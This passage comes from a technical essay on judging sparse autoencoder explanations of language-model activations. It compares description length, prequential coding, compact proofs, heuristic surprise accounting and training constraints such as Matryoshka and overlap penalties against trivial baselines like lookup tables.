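This count still wastes bits by treating the latents as unrelated. If an input is red, it can't also be blue, so the code doesn't need to record separately that the blue latent is off. A joint code specifies one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten sizes, which takes 3.32 bits each and 9.97 in total. For the table, it specifies one of 1,000 entries, which also takes 9.97 bits. Since all 1,000 inputs are equally likely, no lossless code can do better on average. The table's advantage under the other two counts therefore comes from inefficient coding of the factored latents.

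This creates a problem for independent additivity. Ayonrinde and colleagues use separate entropies to keep latents easy to interpret, but with enough data this count favours the lookup table. A compromise is to treat the ten colours as one group, the shapes as another and the sizes as a third. The code then takes 9.97 bits, and a reader can still understand an input's colour without considering its shape or size.

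The break-even points in the table are low because the example has few possible inputs. After 36,000 samples, each input has occurred about 36 times. With ten attributes instead of three, a full table would have ten billion entries, and even under the upper bound it would become shorter than the factored dictionary only after about 73 billion samples. Long passages of text rarely recur, so a table of contexts would keep growing.

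The break-even points also depend on the precision of the dictionary. If each number takes ½ log₂ n bits instead of 7, the table becomes shorter after about 39,500 samples under the upper bound and 334,000 under separate entropies. These changes are modest, but they show that a two-part code depends on a choice unrelated to how well the dictionary explains the data.

### Charging for the dictionary through prediction

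Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") removes the need to choose a precision for the dictionary, because the sender never transmits the dictionary. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the basic method. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models and agree on how to train them. They then repeat three steps:

1. The sender encodes the next item using the current model's predictions.
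2. The receiver, who has the same model, decodes the item.
3. Both update their models on that item in exactly the same way.

An item to which the model assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the whole message takes

L = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

By the end of the message, the receiver has the trained model as well as the data. The bits that account for the model are spread through the message, because the early items take more bits to encode than they would with the finished model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the length of the final model from these extra bits. On a plot of the loss for each new item, these bits are the area between the curve and the level where it settles.

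Blier and Ollivier (2018) argued informally in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a prequential code contains the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this with a theorem that the prequential regret, a measure of the extra bits, is an upper bound on a description length for the parameters. That length depends on which trained parameters the learning algorithm tends to produce.

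The choice of code can make an enormous difference. Blier and Ollivier measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of two image collections to someone who already has the images. These are their results in thousands of bits:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform code, no learning | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | More than 8,600 | More than 428,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
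| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code treats the weights as random variables, so it uses fewer bits on weights whose exact values matter less. The rows involve different networks, and the two-part figures include only the weights. Even so, deep learning looks far worse than no learning under a two-part code with full-precision weights, yet it compresses the labels well under a prequential code. A crude two-part count could similarly make a useful dictionary look worse than it is.

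Retraining a network after every item would take too long, so researchers work in blocks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes a version in which the sender uses a uniform code for the first block of labels. The sender and receiver then each train a model on that block, use it to encode and decode the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far.

The sender would round each activation to the agreed tolerance, then encode it with a dictionary learned from the earlier ones. In the coloured shapes example, a learner that only memorises has to receive every new combination in full, at 700 bits each. After 1,000 random samples, about 368 of the 1,000 combinations have not yet appeared, so new combinations add an average of 257 bits to the next sample. Once all 1,000 have appeared, the learner has received 700,000 bits of raw activations.

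A learner that looks for sums and differences of earlier activations needs only the 28 activations that determine the rest, which take 19,600 bits. The two learners differ by 680,400 bits, close to the 679,000 in the two-part count, but here the difference comes from failed predictions rather than from explicitly counting the dictionary's bits. The prequential code also needs no separate test set, because the model predicts every item before training on it.

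However, the sender and receiver must not hide data in the procedure they agree on beforehand. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) includes the procedure's length in the total, and notes that this length grows if someone writes information about the dataset into the procedure. The combined length of the source code and everything needed to run it is an upper limit on the procedure's length. This length matters little when two methods differ by a few lines of code, but it can matter when their starting points are very different.

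Tokenized SAEs start training with a table of activations for isolated tokens. At 7 bits per number, GPT-2's table takes 270 million bits. A prequential count that treated the table as part of the agreed starting point would omit those bits. Being able to compute the table by running GPT-2 doesn't justify omitting it, because a receiver with both GPT-2 and the text could compute every other activation too.

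Prequential length also depends on how quickly a method learns. Two SAEs could end with the same dictionary but have different lengths because one needed more data to find it. Ramírez and Sapiro limited this effect by using sequential coding only for a few statistical settings, such as how often coefficients are active, which they estimated from the patches already sent. They transmitted the dictionary separately. A comparison that also uses prequential coding for the dictionary needs to keep the training procedure the same or report how much of the difference in length comes from learning speed.

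## When the shorter description is not the better explanation

Including the dictionary in the description length penalizes dictionaries that store the data, but the shortest description can still be a poor explanation. A dictionary can shorten the description by merging features that often occur together, or by letting a specific latent absorb a general one. Unreadable codes can also be about as short as an SAE's. The bit counts for these cases are illustrative calculations, not published measurements.

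### Features that occur together

Replacing latents for A and B with latents for A alone, B alone and both together always lowers L0, but the effect on the number of bits depends on how often the features coincide. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the bits per input are:

| Inputs with both A and B | Two latents, coded separately | Three latents, coded separately | Joint code, either dictionary |
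|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 2.5% | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.923 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

Comparing description lengths therefore rules out the split when A and B are unrelated, which comparing L0 cannot do. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using this comparison to decide when to split. But the break-even correlation is low, at about 0.16. Counting the bits needed for the dictionary hardly changes the result. At GPT-2's size and 7 bits per number, the extra direction takes 5,376 bits, and at 8% co-occurrence the split recovers these in about 21,000 inputs.

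The split dictionary compresses the activations well, but whether it is a good explanation depends on how later layers use A and B. If they read A and B separately and add their effects, the dictionary describes three mechanisms where the network has two. Its latent for A alone fires on only 2% of inputs, although A is present on 10%. But if a later neuron responds only when both features are present, the combined latent corresponds to something the network uses. The activations could be identical in both cases, so counting the bits needed to describe them cannot distinguish the two.

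The result also depends on the text. If A and B coincided on 1% of inputs instead of 8%, the two-latent dictionary would become the shorter one without any change to the network.

Most of the saving comes from describing the correlation, which doesn't require merging the features. A code can send A, then send B using the probability of B given A. This takes 0.680 bits, slightly less than the split dictionary with separate codes, and leaves both latents intact.

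### General and specific features

Hierarchies cause a similar problem. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. The dictionary can keep one latent for animals and one for birds, or the "bird" latent can absorb the "animal" direction, so that the "animal" latent fires only on animals that aren't birds.

| Latents and code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact, coded separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
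| "Bird" absorbs "animal", coded separately | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| Both intact, tree code | 0.15 | 0.569 |

With separate codes, absorption saves about a quarter of the bits. Description length then rewards absorption, just as L0 does. The tree code, which Ayonrinde and colleagues propose, avoids this by sending "bird" only when "animal" is active. If H(p) is the entropy of a latent that is active with probability p, the tree code takes

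H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) ≈ 0.569 bits

(The paper's formula for the tree's L0 adds the probability of a bird given an animal, which would make L0 0.6. It should add the overall probability of a bird, which gives 0.15.)

The tree code is only 0.004 bits per input shorter than absorption, but its structure takes few bits to describe. Naming the parent of "bird" among 25,000 latents takes about 15 bits, which the shorter code offsets after about 4,000 inputs.

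Larger families need a more detailed code. Suppose the 10% of inputs that mention animals divide equally into ten kinds. If each kind has its own latent and there is no "animal" latent, separate codes take 0.808 bits. A tree code that sends "animal" and then a separate yes or no for each kind takes 0.938 bits, so the absorbed dictionary is shorter. The tree code is shorter, at 0.801 bits, only if it also uses the fact that each animal belongs to exactly one kind. Ayonrinde and colleagues' result that the hierarchical code is always shorter holds for one parent and one child, but not for this family. A researcher who already suspects a hierarchy can check it by counting bits, but a count that treats latents separately will tend to be lower for dictionaries that omit the hierarchy.

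### Dense and clustered codes at matched error

The earlier GPT-2 comparison set the SAE's 1,405 bits per token against 5,376 for the exact activation. A dense code that explains only 93% of the variance, as the SAE does, needs at most

(768/2) log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1,473 bits

This is the Gaussian bound for 768 dimensions with equal variance. Data with the same total variance but more structure need fewer bits. Nearly all of the SAE's apparent advantage over the raw activation therefore came from the difference in precision.

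Real activations are probably far from this worst case. In the informal GPT-2 clustering experiment, an 11.6-bit cluster label captured 87% of the variance. Capturing that much in equal-variance Gaussian data would take about 1,130 bits. If the same clustering worked equally well on the activations in the SAE example, the label and a coded correction could capture 93% of the variance in about 355 bits, a quarter of the SAE's bit count.

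A comparison within the clustering experiment is safer. At 95% of the variance, the cluster label and the correction take about 541 bits. An SAE with 32 active latents, the same width of 3,072 and 7-bit values takes

32 × (7 + log₂ 3,072) ≈ 595 bits

Dictionaries of equal width take the same number of bits, so they cancel out. The clustering total assumes Gaussian errors spread evenly over all dimensions, and the forum comment that supplied the scores did not give the SAE's width.

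Small changes to the SAE's code reverse the ranking. Sending its active latents as an unordered set lowers its total to about 477 bits. Reducing its values to 5 bits each instead lowers the original total to 531 bits. A better code for the clustering's errors could also lower the clustering's total. The SAE is therefore not clearly better than a lookup table with a correction attached when the two are compared on bits alone.

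Two descriptions with the same error can also contain different information. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) constructs two reconstructions with equal squared error and equal L0. A linear probe recovers one variable better from the first reconstruction and another variable better from the second.

Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra penalty for changing what linear probes could predict. Across three pairs of SAEs, the penalty reduced these changes by 10.6–11.4% while reconstruction error stayed almost the same. The reduction was an average over many possible probes, and some did worse. Probes restricted to a few latents were tested on only one pair of SAEs, trained on Pythia, and showed no improvement. Still, two decompositions can match on both error and sparsity while losing different information.

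### Can researchers measure independent additivity?

Ayonrinde and colleagues add the condition of independent additivity because the shortest code may be unreadable. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of latent values, the condition is

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Descriptions in words can be combined, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" are in "the big blue bouncy ball". If the descriptions of latents didn't combine in this way, a reader would have to study combinations of latents, and 25,000 latents have more than 300 million pairs.

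The condition rules out some compressed codes. A code that reaches the Gaussian bound has to encode many activations together, and the individual parts of its message may not mean anything on their own. A decoder that combines latents nonlinearly can cause the same problem.

However, Ayonrinde and colleagues say that any linear decoder meets the condition, because each latent adds its own vector. They say the same of raw activations, although they also describe dense activations as too entangled to interpret. These statements use different senses of adding, since the vectors in a linear decomposition always add up even though their meanings may not.

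In the vector sense, the condition excludes neither dense codes nor lookup tables. A dense code that rounds each of the 768 coordinates separately would have a linear decoder and take roughly 1,670 bits to capture 93% of the variance, about a quarter of a bit more per coordinate than the Gaussian bound. A clustering meets the condition trivially because it has only one active entry. Excluding unreadable codes requires the stronger sense, in which a latent's meaning or effect doesn't depend on which others are active.

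Part of that stronger condition is measurable. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, SAEs that use one set of latents to reconstruct several layers. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer sums the contributions from the active latents and applies a nonlinear function to the total. If one latent supplies nearly all of the total, a reader can predict the neuron's response from that latent alone. The paper's interaction measure adds up the contributions from all the other latents, weighted by how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output.

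In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest latent accounted on average for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron in the second layer retained 10% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction. Training with a moderate penalty on interactions raised the retained share to 63%.

A small increase in reconstruction error can evidently accompany a large loss of function. A stronger penalty raised the strongest latent's share to 80% and increased reconstruction error by only 20%, but it halved the loss recovered by the full reconstruction in the second layer. Automated interpretability scores barely changed.

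The measure sometimes overstates interaction. If a ReLU neuron has no bias and receives contributions of 2 and 1, its output is 3, the sum of the outputs each would produce alone. The measure still counts the smaller contribution as interaction. As a check, the researchers used Shapley-Taylor indices, an established but much slower way to separate individual effects from joint ones. These also showed that the penalty shifted effects from pairs of latents to single latents.

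Low interaction doesn't rule out a degenerate decomposition either. The lookup table for coloured shapes has one active latent per input, so that latent always supplies 100% of a neuron's input. In the factored dictionary, a neuron that depends equally on colour, shape and size gets only a third of its input from any one latent. A penalty on interactions could therefore favour merging features in an SAE that has spare latents.

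### What the receiver already has

Description length also depends on what the receiver already knows. Conditional description length, written L(x | y), is the number of bits needed to send x to someone who has y. For example, if the receiver has the text, it supplies the indices into a token table, so only the table's entries take bits.

A fair comparison has to give the receiver the same information for every method. If the receiver already has the text when decoding a tokenized SAE, it must also have the text when decoding an ordinary one. A latent that fires at the same strength on every "told" and nowhere else then takes no bits per token, because the receiver can predict it. The comparison should count only activity that an agreed method can't predict from the current token and the earlier text.

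The method has to be agreed on because a receiver who also has the network could run it on the text. The conditional description length of the activations would then be close to zero, and an SAE would have nothing to compress.

Sending the network along with the text takes relatively few bits per token. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each. Spread over 300 million tokens, this is about 13 bits per token, and the text adds at most 15.6. The receiver can then run the network on the text and compute every activation at every layer, up to rounding, from a total of about 29 bits per token. The SAE takes as many as 1,405 bits per token to describe one layer imperfectly.

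Judged by description length, the best description of the activations is the network itself, which is what researchers want to explain. It is short because this measure leaves out the computation needed to decode a message. Restricting the decoder to a sum of directions rules out this answer, but the choice of explanation then depends largely on the restriction, when it was supposed to depend on description length.

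An explanation should therefore compress something that is still hard even with both the text and the weights available. One candidate is the work of establishing how the network behaves on all its inputs.

### Understanding that shortens a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) presents a way to test explanations of neural networks. A researcher uses an explanation to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy from its weights. A mathematical argument shows that the guarantee is valid for any weights. The record of the program's calculations is the main part of the proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof.

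There are two trivial ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. One is to state that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. The other is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should let us prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less work than running every input.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number.

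The cubic proof uses some of this understanding. It separates the attention mechanism from the direct path that bypasses it, then shows that checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers covers all the others. Shorter proofs also use the pattern of attention and replace large matrices with simpler approximations.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
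| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Further reductions in operations are much smaller and weaken the guarantee considerably. Among proofs of the same type, those that approximated the network more closely tended to give stronger guarantees.

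This test rightly gives no credit to a lookup table of the network's answers. The table saves no work, because the program still has to run the network on each input to check the entry. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, explicitly require the program to return a valid guarantee even if the explanation is false, so an explanation can't help by simply stating the network's accuracy.

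The coloured shapes example shows how a proof could distinguish a useful factorisation from a merely short code. Suppose a network scores each input by adding one effect for its colour, one for its shape and one for its size. A program could calculate the 30 effects and add the smallest of each kind to find the lowest score among all 1,000 inputs. If the network treated every combination differently, this shortcut wouldn't exist, so checking all 1,000 cases might be the best available proof, and a lookup table would be the right explanation.

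Wu and colleagues used the method to compare explanations of the same networks. Earlier researchers had given two different accounts of how small networks learn the multiplication tables of finite groups, but neither account alone yielded a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues' explanation, which builds on both, gave a proof that ran three times faster than brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on the permutations of five objects. The guarantee was weaker for the rest, which could mean either that the explanation was wrong or that the proof's bound was too loose.

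Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Previous researchers had described what the feed-forward layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues call this a "null interpretation" because it does not explain how the layer works. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

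*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs test accuracy and simplicity together. But the evidence comes from very small networks, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs did not lead to new kinds of insight. They also found that errors accumulate quickly. When they approximated four matrices separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

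The same problem limits proofs for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder in principle. The error from each layer passes to the next, which can amplify it and adds an error of its own. Bounds for individual feed-forward layers can be informative, but the bound for the full model is uninformative even at 33 million parameters.

### Estimates in place of guarantees

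The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the research by Gross and colleagues, considers proofs too strict for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way small, incidental effects might combine, even if nothing suggests they do. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which assume such effects are unrelated until someone finds a connection. They give a best estimate instead of a guarantee. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

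ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation in bits of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin flip and takes 1 bit to describe, for a total of 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. Describing the matching gates takes 23 bits, and the outputs then take no further bits.

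Surprise accounting keeps the given circuit fixed and counts the coincidences in its behaviour that remain unexplained. The shortest description of the outputs would instead be a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, which does not explain why the given circuit always outputs TRUE. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is the preferred explanation for memorised facts only if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

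The count still depends on how likely each alternative was assumed to be beforehand. The example treats each gate as equally likely to be AND or OR, but researchers have no obvious set of alternative networks to compare a trained network with.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, suggests as a standard for full understanding that the total surprise should be no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC has increasingly focused on a more practical standard, which it generally considers easier. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this standard, which is to use a network's structure to estimate its outputs better than running it on random inputs would.

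*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on wide networks with random weights. Trained networks remain an open problem, and the paper suggests that explaining them may require their training history as well as their final weights. These methods do not yet work on one of AlgZoo's networks that has only 432 parameters.

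## Constraints and tests that catch what bit counts miss

Compact proofs and heuristic explanations do not yet work on language models, but researchers have less demanding safeguards for SAEs. Some constrain training so that splitting or absorption no longer lowers the loss. Others test the trained dictionary on data or tasks where a trivial solution should do badly. None of these safeguards rules out every trivial solution.

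### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE trains several dictionaries at once, each inside the next like a set of Russian dolls. Its loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the latents in the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ those in the next, and x̂ₙ all of them.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the general latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the latent for "short" is only in the larger ones. If the general latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest dictionary cannot reconstruct the "starts with S" direction for that word. When the feature has strength one, the squared error rises by 1 in every nested dictionary that contains the general latent but not the specific one.

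Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The full dictionary had 65,536 latents, and the smallest nested one had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

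They also trained SAEs on a small language model of children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the matching latent stopped firing on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent had absorbed that case. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female words still fired on the name.

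Matryoshka SAEs do well in SAEBench's tests of absorption and splitting, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nesting "does not fully resolve SAE pathologies". One gap is that absorption adds no error to the loss when the general and specific latents enter at the same level, because every nested dictionary then contains both or neither.

Nesting also does not penalize a lookup table that fits inside the smallest dictionary. The table for coloured shapes has 1,000 entries, so if the smallest dictionary had 2,048 latents, every nested reconstruction would be perfect, and the table would still have a lower L0 than the factored dictionary. If the smallest dictionary had only 30 latents, the factored solution could rebuild every input at every level, but the table could not.

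### Penalties on overlapping latents

Splitting and absorption often produce latents with similar directions. When a specific latent fully absorbs a general one of equal strength, their cosine similarity is 0.71. The closest entries in the coloured shapes table have a similarity of 0.67, while the factored directions are all perpendicular.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty for overlap between any two latents:

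‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ + λ‖tril(DᵀD)‖²

The matrix DᵀD contains the dot products between all the directions in the dictionary, and tril keeps each pair once. If we leave out each direction's product with itself, which is constant for unit directions, the penalty is 19,500λ for the lookup table and zero for the factored dictionary.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises only high similarities between latents. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has more than two billion pairs, so the method takes shortcuts. According to Jin and colleagues, who reuse them, it compares latents only within random blocks and only on some training steps. The blocks change each time, so two similar latents eventually land in the same block.

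These penalties ignore how strongly the latents fire. The "short" latent in the first-letter experiments had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" feature, but absorbed it by firing strongly. A penalty on squared similarity would be 0.014 for this overlap, compared with 0.5 for absorption between features of equal strength.

C²R, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, takes activity into account. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar direction and penalises

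ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where ρ is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over a batch of inputs. This sum favours keeping a feature in one latent. If one latent has the value 1 on 100 inputs, its norm is 10. If two latents share the work and fire on 50 inputs each, their norms are 7.07 each, or 14.1 together. An L1 penalty would be 100 in both cases.

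The factor ρ² stops the penalty from pushing unrelated latents together. When Jin and colleagues removed it, a score for how well the model's predictions are preserved fell from 0.963 to 0.844. On this scale, 1 means no change and 0 means as much damage as wiping out the layer.

The factor also closes a gap in their theoretical argument. Suppose the latent for a specific remainder takes over a fraction α of a general feature. Let A be the general feature's total squared activity when it occurs without the remainder, and B the remainder's total squared activity. The sum of the two norms is smallest not at α = 0 but at

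α = 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

The median ratio A/B in their trained SAEs was 81.56, which puts the minimum at about α = 0.10. Based on the norms alone, a little absorption would therefore minimize the penalty. But the two directions are perpendicular at α = 0, so ρ² and the full penalty for the pair are both zero there. Whether training reaches that point depends on how heavily the loss weights the penalty relative to sparsity.

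Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents and 100 active per token. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Similarity to closest latent | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

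All three remedies reduced absorption substantially, with Matryoshka the most effective. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within measurement uncertainty, as are most of the differences in splitting. Training on another text collection, The Pile, gave the same order for absorption. In Qwen3-8B, the plain BatchTopK SAE had an absorption rate of only 0.007, so there was little absorption to remove. The papers on Matryoshka SAEs and C²R also report gains on two tests that measure how deleting latents affects a classifier, but these are the metrics that failed Chanin's audit.

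Low overlap is not evidence that training has found features, because a random dictionary would have low overlap too. In a random dictionary of the same size, each direction would have a similarity of about 0.09 to its closest neighbour, slightly lower than the 0.099 for C²R. A token table also has low overlap to the extent that its entries point in different directions.

### Matching-pursuit encoders

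Matching pursuit, the step-by-step search that ITDA uses with stored activations, can also serve as the encoder of an SAE trained with an ordinary reconstruction loss. Once the encoder has picked the "animal" latent and subtracted its contribution, nothing remains along that direction, so a "bird" latent has to match only what distinguishes birds from other animals.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests this on artificial data with 20 features: 11 general ones, three of which have three specific features each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed general features into specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs avoided this but distorted the specific features, giving those in the same family directions that partly opposed one another. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the whole arrangement when features in the same family overlapped little or moderately, but it also failed when they overlapped strongly.

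On four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs did with the same number of active latents. Its error also fell whenever it could use more active latents than in training. A TopK SAE's error could rise in that case, because its decoder had adapted to a fixed number.

But the greedy choice at each step favours specific combinations. Suppose a dictionary contains both the 30 factored directions and the 1,000 table entries. The activation for a large red circle has a dot product of 1.73 with its own table entry and 1 with each of the directions for "large", "red" and "circle". The encoder picks the table entry, which reconstructs the whole activation, so the factored latents go unused.

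A similar pattern appeared on handwritten digits when Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a matching-pursuit SAE with 1,000 latents and ten steps per image. The latents with the largest values looked like clean, idealised digits. The encoder tended to select these first, then refine the result by adding pen strokes. Costa and colleagues see a hint of hierarchy in this order, but it also resembles clustering followed by corrections. Good reconstruction doesn't show which description is better. The matching-pursuit SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested reconstructed well without recovering the known features.

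### Training on what the network does

An SAE can preserve most of the variance and still lose something the network needs. End-to-end training addresses this by running the rest of the network on the reconstruction and comparing the outputs:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)) + sparsity penalty

Here p(x) and p(x̂) are the network's predicted probabilities with the original activation and with the reconstruction, and KL measures how much they differ. Representing variation that doesn't affect the network's predictions no longer lowers the SAE's loss. VPD applies the same principle to weights.

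A good lookup table passes this test on familiar data. It returns the same activation that the network produced, so the later layers' computations, the predictions and the output of any probe don't change. No test that measures only what happens after the reconstruction can distinguish a perfect copy of the activations from a perfect explanation of them.

Training on outputs alone also allows a cruder table. Suppose the later layers output "yes" or "no" for each of the 1,000 coloured shapes. A table with one latent per combination could reproduce all the answers with just two output vectors, one stored activation that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no". Most of its reconstructions would have the wrong colour, shape or size. Measuring activation error as well as output error would expose this table, but not the table of exact copies.

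Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE combines activation error with the preservation of readouts, which are linear probes fitted to the activations. Its loss is

α‖X − X̂‖² / ‖X‖² + γ‖(K_X − K_X̂)Y‖² / ‖K_X Y‖² + sparsity penalty

X contains a batch of n activations, one per row, and Y contains targets for the probes to predict. α and γ are weights. The matrix

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any target into the predictions of the best linear probe on X, where λ discourages large probe weights. The γ term therefore measures how much the probes' predictions change when they are refitted to the reconstructions.

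The activation error is still necessary because refitted probes can adapt to changes that the network cannot. If the SAE rotated all the activations together, every refitted probe would make the same predictions as before, but the network's later layers have fixed weights and would process the rotated activations incorrectly.

The three GPT-2 SAEs that reduced probe distortion by about 11% had uneven benefits. About two thirds of randomly chosen targets clearly favoured the new SAEs. On ordinary text, the average damage to GPT-2's predictions was no worse than with the standard SAEs, within a margin set for the test. But the new SAEs did worse on indirect object identification, where the model has to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names, so an average over ordinary text can miss the loss of a particular ability.

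Matching Jacobians, which Olah proposed for transcoders, is stricter than matching outputs. A comparable test for an SAE is to change one attribute of an input and check whether the reconstruction changes accordingly.

### Withheld combinations

The clearest way to expose a lookup table is to test it on combinations it has never stored. Suppose we withhold 100 of the 1,000 coloured shapes at random and build both dictionaries from the other 900. Those 900 still include every colour, shape and size, so the factored dictionary rebuilds all 100 exactly. The table can only return a stored neighbour that matches on at most two attributes, so it explains 26% of the variance in the withheld shapes, as it did for the missing large red circle.

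The dictionary with one latent for each pair of colour and shape, and one for each size, would pass this version of the test, which withholds inputs at random. Each pair occurs in ten sizes, and the chance that a random selection removes all ten for any pair is below one in a hundred million. To catch this dictionary, we have to withhold whole pairs, such as red circles of every size. The dictionary then has no latent for "red circle" and gets at most two of the three attributes right, while the factored dictionary still succeeds.

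Some trivial solutions don't store combinations, so their error will not rise much on withheld combinations, though it may already be high. A token table does as well on new sentences as on old ones if the tokens are the same, and a random dictionary has stored no examples.

Deshpande ran a controlled test of this kind on artificial data. Some features were weak, so an ordinary reconstruction loss gave them little priority, and the targets Y trained the SAE to protect probes that depended on them. On new examples that combined those features in new ways, median probe distortion fell about 24%, from 0.176 to 0.133. (The paper gives 25.3%, which may be the median of the reductions in individual runs.) Distortion was lower in all ten runs, with no increase in reconstruction error. However, the new examples used the same features that the training targets had protected, so the result doesn't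 show what happens to features the targets didn't cover.

Several results suggest that SAE latents transfer poorly in language models. Wang and colleagues' ordinary SAE missed nearly all backtracking once the cue words were gone, and Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. But these findings concern what the latents detect, and an SAE could reconstruct new activations well even if its latents failed as detectors. A direct counterpart of the coloured shapes test would remove chosen pairs of concepts from the SAE's training text, keep each concept in other contexts, and measure reconstruction on the missing pairs.

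Repeating the training is another useful check. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes pairing each latent in one SAE with a counterpart in another. The pairs fell into two groups, one with very similar directions and one with little resemblance. Many latents without a close counterpart were still interpretable, so a failed match doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless.

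A successful match is also limited evidence. Two independent random dictionaries would have almost no close matches, so they would fail this check, but two SAEs that both learned a token table would match very well. Training the SAEs on different text is a more demanding test. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, apparently the conference version of Peng and colleagues' paper, reports evidence that SAEs recover shared features from different training data. This is encouraging, but common words recur in any large collection of text, so token tables could match here too.

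### Scoring the gain over trivial baselines

Since good scores often come easily, a new method should get credit only for what it adds to the best trivial one. For description length, we can define the gain as

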